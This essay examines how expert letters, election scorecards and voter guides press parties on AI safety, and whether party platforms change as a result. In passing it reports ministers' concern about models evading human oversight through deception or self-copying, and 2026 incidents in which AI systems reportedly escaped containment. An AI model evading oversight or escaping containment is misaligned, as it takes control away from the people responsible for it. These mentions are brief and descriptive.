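# Expert letters and election scorecards in AI safety politics: how they work and whether they change party platforms

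## What expert letters, scorecards and party platforms are

Campaigners use expert letters and election scorecards to press political parties on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). An expert letter is a warning or demand signed by scientists, engineers or other specialists. With a scorecard, campaigners grade parties or candidates on whether they back a list of policies, and publish the grades before people vote.

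Signatures and headlines are easy to count, but they don't show whether a party changes its programme when experts sign such a letter or a campaign group puts a question mark next to the party's logo. Even a changed programme doesn't prove that the letter or scorecard had an effect, since the party may have been moving towards that position already.

### The tools

An open letter is a public text in which named people, sometimes joined by organisations, ask a government, party or company to act. The signers count on everyone else to notice who signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed. That letter is interesting largely because its signers work for the companies they want the government to be able to slow.

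A letter can also contain a threat. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which a group named Guardrails Action warned US politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

An expert statement is a very short open letter, often a single sentence, in which specialists state a judgement they share. In AI, the model for such statements is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signers treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People had found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so the organisers kept the statement short to make that easier. The signers ask only that readers take the risk seriously. They propose no law, agency or deadline, so a party leader could agree with the whole statement without changing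 the party's platform.

A scorecard is a published table that rates parties, candidates or legislators on a fixed list of policies, which its makers ask voters to compare before voting. Some scorecards rate stated positions and others rate voting records. Before Australia's 2025 federal election, campaigners rated parties on whether they backed an AI safety institute and an AI law. The graphic with Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows a green "Yes" tick for the Greens and orange question marks for both Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition. John Pane, who chairs the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, instead rated the major parties on how they had voted on six bills in the previous parliament. A party can improve its rating on the first kind of scorecard by answering a question, but has to wait for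 another vote to improve it on the second.

News outlets also make scorecards, and theirs can leave readers to judge whether a high score is good. *Newsweek* gave every member of the US Congress an AI score from one (a sceptic) to five (a booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

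With a voter guide, voters grade the candidates themselves. The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* for the 2026 US midterm elections consists of five questions about AI to ask a candidate, with tips on judging the answers. The group also wrote a companion guide with advice for campaigns on how to talk about AI.

A candidate pledge is a promise that campaigners draft and ask candidates to adopt. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a coalition of more than 50 grassroots organisations asks politicians to reject money from Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This pledge is about donations, so a candidate could keep it and still vote against every AI safety bill. Below, "pledge" on its own means any specific promise whose fulfilment somebody can check, whoever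 drafted it.

### Three documents that go by the name of platform

A platform is a party's written programme, but the word covers documents that parties write at different times and treat in different ways.

In Britain it means the election manifesto. The Institute for Government's *What is a manifesto?* describes a document in which a party sets out what it would do if it won, normally published about three weeks before polling day. Manifestos have grown. Labour made seven specific pledges in 1945, while Labour and the Conservatives each made more than 160 in 2019. No statute obliges a government to carry them out. A manifesto promise does have one concrete use after the election, though: under the Salisbury convention, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that the winning party had outlined in its manifesto. (Whether this holds for coalition and minority governments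 is a matter of dispute.)

New Zealand parties also write manifestos, but a campaigner there cannot assume that one will be available in time. According to *Party priorities in different pre-election New Zealand policy statements, 1984-2023*, Labour's full manifestos for elections between 1996 and 2011 were internal documents that became widely available only after the vote. In 2017 Labour published none beforehand. In 2023 it released the full text one day before polls opened at home and after overseas voting had started, a delay that Mackay (2023) criticised in *Seeking full manifestos from all parties*. The alternatives are webpages, brochures and speeches, which are not interchangeable with a manifesto. Labour's manifestos and webpages covered about 25 issues on average, by a measure that discounts issues with only a passing mention, while its television broadcasts covered about 14. The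 rival National Party often posted policies on subjects that it felt it had to cover but hoped would not come up in the campaign. A line in a long document may therefore be weak evidence that the party cares about the issue.

The Australian Labor Party (ALP) has a national platform that remains in place between elections. ALP's *Our Vision For Australia* describes it as a statement of the party's beliefs, values and programme for government. Delegates adopt it at a national conference every three years. Under the National Constitution of the ALP (2023), conference decisions bind every member, and the party's federal MPs must take whatever action is possible to implement the platform and may not collectively express a view that contradicts it. But the constitution also says that all of this is "only binding in honour", so nobody can take a Labor government to court over it. The MP Kate Thwaites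 called the new platform "policy scaffolding" in her foreword to the consultation draft that the ALP (2026) sent to its members.

Labor also makes promises for particular elections, and these can be separate from its platform. The Australian government's published legal definition of an election commitment covers any policy that a party in parliament has publicly said it intends to pursue after a general election, whether or not the policy is in a platform. Someone checking what Labor has promised on AI therefore has to look at both its platform and its election commitments.

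American parties write a national platform every four years for the presidential election. Delegates usually adopt it at the convention that nominates the candidate (The Christian Science Monitor, *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party*). The first platform, in 1840, was about 500 words long, while the Democrats' 2020 platform was 42,092 words by the count in Fortune (2020). The Republicans' 2024 platform was 16 pages long. In it, the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, Semafor reported.

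A party can also decline to write a new platform. In 2020 the Republican National Committee resolved not to adopt one until 2024. Fortune treated this as having no platform, whereas Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* records it as re-adopting the 2016 text. Either way, campaigners could not have added a new sentence to the platform that year.

American parties usually adopt national platforms every four years, so the 2026 midterm elections fall between platforms. A letter or voter guide published this year can change what individual candidates promise, but the next national platforms would be due in 2028.

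### Platform and government policy

Government policy is what a party does or announces in office, and it can include measures that were not in the platform or break promises that were. Five days after winning the 1997 election, the British Labour Party announced that the Bank of England would have operational independence, which was not in its manifesto. The Liberal Democrats had promised to scrap university tuition fees, but in 2010 they entered a coalition with the Conservatives and set out a policy to triple them. The Institute for Government gives both examples.

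*National AI Plan*, by the Australian ministers Charlton and Ayres, announced A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute. This is government policy, regardless of what the party's platform said at the time. In the same plan, the government dropped the mandatory AI guardrails it had proposed a year earlier, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. A campaigner who had asked for both the institute and the guardrails would have to record one gain and one loss.

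### A ladder of four rungs

It helps to sort what parties do by how firmly it commits them:

1. Attention: people in the party talk about AI safety at all.
2. Stated position: a leader, spokesperson or candidate says which side the party or candidate is on, in a speech or in reply to a questionnaire.
3. Written pledge: the party puts a promise into its platform, specific enough for someone to check later.
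4. Enacted rule: a law or regulation is in force, or a public body has the money and staff to do the job.

Political scientists call the first of these salience and distinguish it from position, because a party can talk about an issue constantly without saying what it would do. Writing about the 2025 Australian election in *The election campaign ignored AI. It's a dangerous blind spot*, Sinha recalled not hearing one serious mention of AI from the major parties, which would leave them below the first rung of the ladder. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the question marks on the scorecard. The Greens' tick counts as a stated position, but it would count as a written pledge only if the promise appeared in their platform.

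Parties can skip rungs of the ladder, as British Labour did with the Bank of England. The ladder measures only how firm a commitment is, not whether it is good, so a party can also climb it with a policy that safety campaigners oppose. The Republicans' 2024 promise to repeal the Biden order, for example, was a written pledge as specific as a promise to pass a new law.

A recent Australian campaign changed a party platform. *Labor national conference will discuss AI at annual three-day event in Adelaide* (de Silva) reported that unions had been sharpening their demands on AI and jobs before Labor's July 2026 conference. The day before it opened, party negotiators agreed to add a "Fair AI Taskforce" to the draft platform, in which unions, ordinary party members and AI experts would draw up policy recommendations. Delegates passed the motion unanimously. A few days later, the law firm Gadens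 (2026) noted that the change guides Labor's policy but lacks the force of law, and that there was no indication of when, or whether, legislation would follow. Gadens also distinguished the taskforce from the mandatory national AI standards that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced on 15 July, which were government policy.

The unions got their written pledge, but it was about workplaces, and it would be a mistake to credit it to people who had been writing letters about the dangers of advanced AI.

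### What AI safety campaigners ask for

Those letters are mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that group changes as the technology improves, a rule for "frontier" models covers different systems from one year to the next unless it sets a fixed threshold. Governments have used the word without defining it. In the ministerial statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers instead described their worries about models that could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves without permission.

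The most common request is for testing by someone other than the developer, preferably before release. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for mandatory, independent evaluations. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), has signatories as different as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

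Many campaigners want an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and advises on them. This is probably the easiest of their demands for a party to promise, because an institute costs little by the standards of a national budget and founding one does not by itself oblige any company to do anything. The lack of obligation is also a weakness, since an institute can test only the models it can access. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on access to American models, and in October 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration lifted a block on giving it early access.

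The coalition that wrote to the Senate makes a bigger request, for binding law. It wants the government, rather than the companies, to set enforceable safety standards, and it wants Congress to leave the states free to go further. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on safety measures, which TVN24 noted contained no means of enforcement.

Some campaigns go further and ask for a halt to certain kinds of development, at least until developers can show it is safe. The July letter from company employees asked for less. Its signers wanted the government to have the means to slow development down but did not ask it to use them immediately. In October, scientists from 34 countries asked for a new international body to set standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep the most advanced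 models cut off from outside networks at first. A letter from experts is evidence of what its signers think, and other experts may disagree. Yann LeCun refused to sign the October appeal, although he shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of its best-known supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes.

Campaigners for a safety institute often cite the Seoul Declaration, a political statement that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. In the fourth paragraph of the UK government's published text, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". This is weaker than a firm promise to found an institute,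 which is how Australian campaigners later read the declaration.

New Zealand is not among the ten. Its government joined only the next day's ministerial statement, in which ministers wrote of working through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that a country without an institute can also sign.

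## How parties decide what goes into a platform

A sentence about AI gets into a platform when someone involved in the drafting wants it there and nobody with the power to remove it objects. Who those people are depends on the party's rules and how tightly its leader controls the text.

### Who holds the pen

When the leader controls the manifesto, a few advisers and senior politicians write the first draft, usually after collecting ideas from the party's spokespeople. The leader settles any disagreements, and the drafters try to keep the text secret until its launch. For example, Theresa May left the drafting of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto to a small circle that included her joint chief of staff, Nick Timothy, and the minister Ben Gummer. She called an early election that April and launched the manifesto a month later. Four days after the launch, she retreated from its plan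 for funding social care.

An outsider who wants a line in a party platform has to reach one of the drafters, or a spokesperson whose suggestions the drafters will read, preferably well before an election is called. A campaigner who starts when the election is announced may have only a few weeks, when the drafters are busiest.

Britain's Labour Party mixes leadership control with votes by members. Under its rules, the party conference approves a programme, and then a joint meeting of senior politicians, members of the party's national executive and union representatives decides which parts of it go into the manifesto. The meeting can therefore leave out a policy that won a conference vote.

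The Australian Labor Party's platform is closer to a true conference document. Party officials circulate a consultation draft, and members and affiliated unions press for changes. Factions and ministers negotiate the wording, and delegates vote. Bargaining can run very late. Negotiators added the AI taskforce the day before the July 2026 conference.

Outsiders had several ways into that conference. Professional Planner's *Super policy centre-stage at Labor Party conference* describes the first official motion, which committed the party to extending employers' compulsory pension contributions to all workers, including those under 18. The policy was reportedly the Australian Services Union's idea. Speakers cited research by a pension fund, Rest Super, which then called on the government to legislate. The reporter attended as a "business observer", a status that lets company representatives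 attend alongside ministers but not vote. The union was in the best position of the three because affiliated unions have their own delegates.

Union delegates were also hostile to AI companies. Senator Tony Sheldon, a former union leader, complained about "tech bros" dictating how AI should work, and one delegate wanted employers to turn any time saved by AI into time off for staff. These delegates would have been sympathetic to someone promoting independent tests of frontier models, but they had other priorities.

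German parties publish their draft programmes, so outsiders can comment on specific proposals. The Berlin research institute HIIG surveyed the parties' digital policies in *What could German digital policy look like after the Bundestag election?* (2025). Some of the programmes it covered were still drafts on 13 January, less than six weeks before polling day, and the parties could still amend them.

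Delegates sometimes have little power over the platform in practice, so campaigners have reason to check before lobbying them. In 2024, Donald Trump's campaign wrote the Republican platform, and the convention's platform committee approved it within a day, behind closed doors. A campaigner who had spent that spring lobbying delegates would not have reached the people who wrote it.

### Counting sentences about AI

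Much of the research on why parties take up an issue relies on counting sentences. For the Manifesto Project, a long-running academic collection of party programmes, trained coders split each text into quasi-sentences, which each make exactly one statement. For example, "We will found an AI safety institute and cut taxes on research" counts as two. The coders assign each quasi-sentence to one category in a fixed scheme, such as environmental protection or market regulation. Researchers treat a category's share of the total as a measure of how salient that subject is to the party.

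Suppose a manifesto has 1,500 quasi-sentences. If six are about AI, AI's salience is 6/1,500, or 0.4%. If 30 are, its salience is 2%.

Measuring the party's position takes a second count. Suppose that 20 of the 30 quasi-sentences favour regulation and the other 10 favour faster adoption. On the log-ratio scale that Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2011, the position is the natural logarithm of the first count divided by the second, after adding a half to each:

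ln(20.5 / 10.5) ≈ 0.67

A score of zero means the two sides balance, and a negative score means the manifesto leans towards faster adoption. Adding one half to each count keeps the formula defined when either count is zero.

The scale is unreliable when there are only a few sentences to score. A manifesto with two sentences on AI, both in favour of regulation, would score ln(2.5/0.5), about 1.61, and so would look far more pro-regulation than the one with 20 such sentences. Adding one sentence in favour of adoption would lower the score to ln(2.5/1.5), about 0.51. Anyone who scores a short passage on AI this way should also publish the raw counts.

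The Manifesto Project's standard scheme has no category for AI. A sentence about AI may be coded under technology, market regulation or something else, depending on what it proposes, so researchers have to find and recode the relevant passages. Guglielmo's *Common Good or Good for Commodities?* describes a database of 38,356 quasi-sentences on digitalisation and AI from Manifesto Project texts. The coding distinguishes proposals from support for the status quo, which would be useful to a campaigner, but the analysis is still under way. Other researchers have started using language models for the scoring. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of environmental positions in the 2024 European elections, used three models to score manifesto sentences.

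These counts have two weaknesses as evidence of what a party wants. First, parties write manifestos strategically. New Zealand's National Party, for example, published policies on subjects it hoped would not come up. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, question whether manifestos are the best source on how important an issue truly is to a party. Second, a count doesn't measure commitment. Thirty sentences that praise responsible innovation without promising anything would count for more than one sentence that promises a funded safety institute.

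### Voters and interest groups

In *Who Responds?*, Klüver and Spoon (2014) compared party manifestos with surveys of the issues voters considered most important, across 63 elections in 18 European countries between 1972 and 2011. They found that parties respond to voters' priorities in their manifestos. Large parties respond more than small ones, and parties in government respond less than those in opposition.

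This is discouraging for AI campaigners, because voters can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. In a poll cited in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, but Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the year's politics. Public priorities can change quickly after an accident or a wave of redundancies. But if his forecast was right, a party that follows voters' priorities has little reason to give AI more than a paragraph.

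Organised groups can also draw a party's attention to an issue. Klüver (2018) argues in *Setting the Party Agenda* that parties listen to interest groups because lobbyists can offer them information, campaign contributions, electoral support and personal rewards. She tested this on German parties across 11 issue areas and seven elections from 1987 to 2009. Parties adjusted their attention to the areas where groups had mobilised, and the groups had more success when voters shared their priorities.

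If the same holds for AI, a letter would influence parties more once the public has become worried for some other reason. Experts who sign letters also offer parties only information, the first item on Klüver's list, whereas a union or an industry-funded committee can add votes or money. I would not rely on this too heavily, though, because the issue areas in studies like this one are broad, and safety tests for frontier models would be a tiny part of any of them. It is also hard to rule out that groups mobilise on subjects that parties were about to take up anyway.

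Political scientists disagree about which issues a party will raise. According to issue ownership theory, parties talk about the subjects on which the public trusts them most, hoping to make those subjects matter more. According to the rival "riding the wave" theory, they talk about whatever already worries voters. Klüver and Sagarzazu (2015), in *Setting the Agenda or Responding to Voters?*, tested the two theories on more than 40,000 press releases that German parties published between 2000 and 2010, and found support only for riding the wave.

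Both theories predict that parties will mostly stay quiet on an issue like AI, which few voters rank first and no party owns. They differ on what would change that. If ownership matters most, a campaigner could help one party build a reputation on AI safety, so that it gains by raising the subject. If parties follow public concern, the campaigner would do better to make the public care. The German evidence favours the second approach, although parties can issue press releases quickly and may be more cautious with a manifesto.

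### Pressure from rival parties

A niche party can put larger parties at a disadvantage if they ignore its issue. In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) describes three ways a mainstream party can react: dismiss the issue by saying nothing about it, accommodate the niche party by moving towards its position, or take an adversarial line by arguing for the opposite. She expands on this argument in *Party Competition between Unequals*.

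Meguid's main point is that these tactics change more than parties' positions. A large party that stays silent on an issue signals to voters that it is unimportant. If the large party copies the niche party's policy, it may take over the issue as its own. If it attacks the policy, it gives the issue publicity and can strengthen the niche party's claim to it. Meguid tested the theory on votes for green and radical-right parties in Western Europe from 1970 to 2000, and it explained the results better than theories based only on positions or institutions.

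Her theory was meant to explain niche parties' votes, not the contents of their rivals' manifestos, but it suggests that a question mark on a scorecard may be strategic. A major party that doesn't answer an AI questionnaire may have no policy, or it may have decided that answering would only draw attention to an issue on which a smaller party looks better.

Research on how the larger parties respond is mixed. Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries (2014) found that other parties put more emphasis on the environment when a green party threatened them electorally. Abou-Chadi (2016) found that successful radical-right parties pulled mainstream parties towards tougher positions on immigration and multiculturalism, but that successful green parties gave them a reason to say less about the environment. He attributes this to issue ownership, meaning that voters associated the environment so strongly with the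 greens that talking about it would have helped the greens.

No party owns AI safety in this way, so a large party could take it up without drawing attention to a rival. But it also faces little electoral threat on the issue. Though the Australian Greens earned a tick on the 2025 scorecard, AI was one of their many policies, and Labor would need some reason to think it was losing votes over AI before responding.

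Even when a large party does adopt a smaller rival's policy, the rival may not be the cause. Before the 2026 Labor conference voted to extend pension contributions to teenagers, the Greens had proposed much the same in parliament, and Labor had voted it down. A Green campaigner could take the conference vote as a victory, but Professional Planner credits the union. (A later section deals with how to test claims like these.)

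### Protest

Hutter and Vliegenthart (2018) examined whether parties in France, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland took up an issue in parliament after the media had covered street protests about it. Parties did respond, and they were more likely to do so if they were in opposition or if their competitors had already reacted.

The study measured activity in parliament, the lowest rung of the ladder in the previous section, so it doesn't show that protesters got anything into a platform. It does suggest approaching an opposition party first about an issue that no party owns, because an opposition party is the most likely to move first and its move makes the others easier to persuade. Klüver and Spoon's finding that governing parties respond less to voters' priorities also suggests starting with the opposition.

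### What parties have written about AI

If parties wrote only about what voters care about most, there would be almost nothing on technology in their manifestos. In fact they have been writing more about it for years. König and Siewert, in *Digitalpolitik der Parteien zur BTW 2021*, counted 571 sentences on digital policy in German federal manifestos in 2013, 831 in 2017 and 1,389 in 2021. (These are totals, so they would also rise if the manifestos simply got longer.)

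In *Why parties take up digitization in their manifestos*, König and Wenzelburger tried to explain this kind of growth in eight Western European countries between 2010 and 2018. They found that parties emphasised digitisation more when they had a record on it from their time in government, when they had more to lose from the status quo and when the subject fitted their existing programme. A party with a record can easily claim competence, and one with a suitable programme can attach the new subject to something its supporters already want.

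The last of these explanations matches what parties have written about AI. *New Issue, Old Topics?* (Goldmann and Weissenbach, 2025) analyzes manifestos for the 2024 European elections from European parties and from national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, along with interviews with members of the European Parliament. AI was not a prominent campaign issue. Left-leaning parties wrote mostly about regulation and AI's effects on society, while right-leaning parties wrote mostly about economic opportunity. The paper concludes that AI reinforced the existing divisions between parties.

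In *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, Jason Tucker examined party manifestos for Britain's 2024 general election and found pledges on AI in nearly all of them. According to the article's summary on the political science blog The Loop, two parties were most concerned with regulation, two with the public interest and one with innovation, while another ignored AI. Tucker welcomed this variety because it ran against a narrowing of public debate about AI's future, and he said the parties' differences on regulation gave voters an important choice.

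In 2025, German parties could take positions on an existing law, the European Union's AI Act. According to HIIG, the Social Democrats supported it, and the Greens called it a cornerstone of "digital civil rights". The liberal FDP wanted to make it friendlier to innovation, and the Christian Democrats did not want Germany to go beyond its requirements. The far-right AfD rejected it as a threat to free expression. HIIG's overview is selective, but it includes no proposals on independent tests of frontier models. An existing law probably makes it easier for parties to state a position, since they can support or oppose it without designing a policy of their own.

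The largest recent study uses speeches instead of manifestos. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They narrowed these to 19,411 by searching for words related to AI and automation, then had a language model pick out the 5,317 about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8% of the main set of 538 speeches that both had coded.

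Speeches that matched the search terms rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of them that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Party families gave the issue similar amounts of attention, and none clearly owned it.

The parties differed in what they said. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of what AI meant for work described a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in about 80–86% of theirs. Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed were support for adoption and investment, 21.8% were regulation and restriction, 20.6% were training and 2.3% were compensation for workers. Governing parties leaned towards opportunity and adoption, and opposition parties towards threat and regulation, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country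 and year.

Social democrats, the party family that includes the Labor and Labour parties of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, spoke of threat and opportunity at similar rates. Those who described a threat generally wanted regulation, and those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted adoption. A campaigner is therefore likely to find both allies and opponents in such a party, and the outcome may depend on which of them drafts the technology chapter.

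All of this concerns AI and jobs, and a politician who worries about redundancies may have no opinion on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But it gives campaigners a reason to present a safety demand in terms the party already uses, such as workers' rights on the left or national security on the right. The party may then adopt only the familiar part of the demand, as Labor did when it promised a taskforce on AI at work.

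### How often parties keep their pledges

A new line in a platform matters more if the party is likely to act on it. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that held executive office after the election at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, in some cases well above 80%. Rates were highest where one party usually governs alone, as in Britain and Canada, and lower where coalitions are normal, as in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. In the United States, presidents' parties averaged over 60%.

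In this research, a statement counts as a pledge only if somebody could test whether it was kept. "We support" is firm enough if it refers to a specific action or outcome, while "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is too vague, despite its confident wording. By this standard, a promise to found an AI safety institute would count, but not a promise to make AI safe. It can be hard to decide which statements qualify. When nine researchers coded part of the same Canadian manifesto, pairs of them agreed on 74% of the pledges on average. They agreed 93% of the time about whether a party had kept a given pledge.

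The more detailed figures come from an earlier manuscript by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), with a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges:

| Parties in office after the election | Pledges at least partly kept |
|---|---|
| All governing parties | 59% (5,044 of 8,547) |
| UK, single-party majority governments | 86% (494 of 575) |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 87% (112 of 129) |
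| Sweden, majority coalition | 68% (92 of 135) |

Whether a governing party kept its pledges depended much more on whether it shared power with another party than on whether it had a majority in parliament. Single-party minority governments did no worse than single-party majorities. For parties in majority coalitions, the odds of keeping a pledge were 0.34 times those of a single-party majority government, after accounting for factors such as economic growth and how long the government lasted. For example, a pledge with an 80% chance of being kept under a single-party majority would have about a 58% chance under a majority coalition.

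Within coalitions, the party that supplied the prime minister had 85% higher odds of keeping a pledge than its partners. Holding the relevant ministry made no significant difference. Pledges were also more likely to be kept if another governing party had promised something similar, which is a good reason to seek the same commitment from several parties where coalitions are common.

These percentages don't measure the effect of getting a promise into a platform. Parties make most of their pledges because they already want the policy, so they may be more likely to drop a promise that campaigners extracted from a reluctant leadership. Some pledges are also fulfilled when the party that made them is out of government. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were at least partly fulfilled. The 12 countries also don't include Australia or New Zealand. Australia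 usually has single-party governments, if the Liberal–National Coalition counts as one party, so it resembles the more reliable group. New Zealand is closer to the less reliable group because its parties normally have to share power, so a pledge from one party there may depend on what its partners have promised.

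## Writing an expert letter: the demand, the signers and the date

The organiser of an expert letter has to decide what to ask for, how much to write, whom to approach for signatures, whom to address and when to publish. They also have to verify the signatures and plan what to do after the launch. Most of these decisions involve trade-offs. Organisers of AI letters have made these decisions quite differently since 2023, so their letters can be compared, but only loosely, because AI itself changed so much over those three years.

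### What to ask for

The "pause letter" of March 2023 was the first AI letter to become world news. It came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If the labs didn't do so quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium.

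The demand was specific but still open to interpretation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers treat the computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, though it didn't propose a number.

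No lab paused. Six months after the letter, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on extinction risk from AI, which puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signers. None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier. This is most likely because the statement, unlike the letter, didn't call for a pause in training, so a chief executive could sign it and carry on training the next model.

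A broad text commits people to less, so more of them will sign it, and a party can agree with it without giving anything up. A narrower demand attracts fewer signers, but it lets the organisers find out whether the party will agree to it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, falls somewhere in between. It is a 30-word call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. A party can support or oppose a prohibition, but it would have to decide for itself how to measure scientific agreement or public support.

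The signers didn't all describe the demand in the same way, either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but Bloomberg's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A party spokesperson who had read both might reasonably ask whether the party was being asked to support a ban.

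In a May 2026 letter to Donald Trump, the conservative group Humans First made a demand that a president can plainly accept or refuse. The signers backed "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier systems before deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval of models. A demand for testing alone might have had those officials' support, but it would have left out half of what Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser and the best-known signer, said he wanted.

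In July 2026, employees of AI companies chose gentler wording for "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI itself could endorse this. It said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, in a company statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

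The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 proposes a new international body, which no single party can deliver, although a party can promise to argue for one. The letter also demands that developers report every security incident in which an AI system escapes its containment, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. This demand is more usable because a national party could put it in its platform almost word for word, and anyone could check a few years later whether the law had changed.

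The pause letter also made practical demands further down, including dedicated regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. These would have suited a party platform better than a six-month pause, which would have ended before many parties next wrote a platform. FLI published a paper of policy recommendations three weeks after the letter, but by then the public argument was about the pause.

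Organisers can also set a deadline. In September 2025, over 200 scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) noted that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had each signed an earlier letter but not this one, and called the demand for binding rules the crucial difference. That fits the pattern, but Musk had signed the pause letter, which called for a government moratorium, so binding rules can't be the whole explanation.

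### How much to write

The pause letter is several hundred words long and cites 12 pieces of research. Every extra sentence gives a potential signer something else to disagree with, and each citation involves researchers who may object to being associated with the letter. Mitchell and two of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticised the letter, although it cited their paper on the dangers of language models. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose cited work argued that AI was already dangerous without reaching human-level intelligence, also objected.

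Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". Academic citation normally works this way, but that didn't prevent a damaging headline. FLI could have written to the cited researchers before the launch, then dropped the references they disliked or at least prepared a response.

A one-sentence text avoids these arguments. In the preamble to *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge is stronger than a widely held private belief because each person also knows that the others share it. A scientist who thinks she is alone in worrying about extinction may say nothing, but she has less to fear from speaking once she can see hundreds of colleagues' names under the sentence. FLI gives the same purpose for its superintelligence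 statement.

In a brief letter, the signers give no reasons and can't answer an objection in advance. The October 2026 scientists answered one by conceding a point. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described some of the recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger safeguards could have prevented. This is close to Yann LeCun's view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, but a reader who accepts it still has a reason to want containment standards.

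A longer text isn't necessarily more specific. In August 2026, OpenAI and about 150 technology firms signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which lists principles for responding to AI-enabled attacks. TechInformed pointed out that it contained no deadlines.

### Who signs

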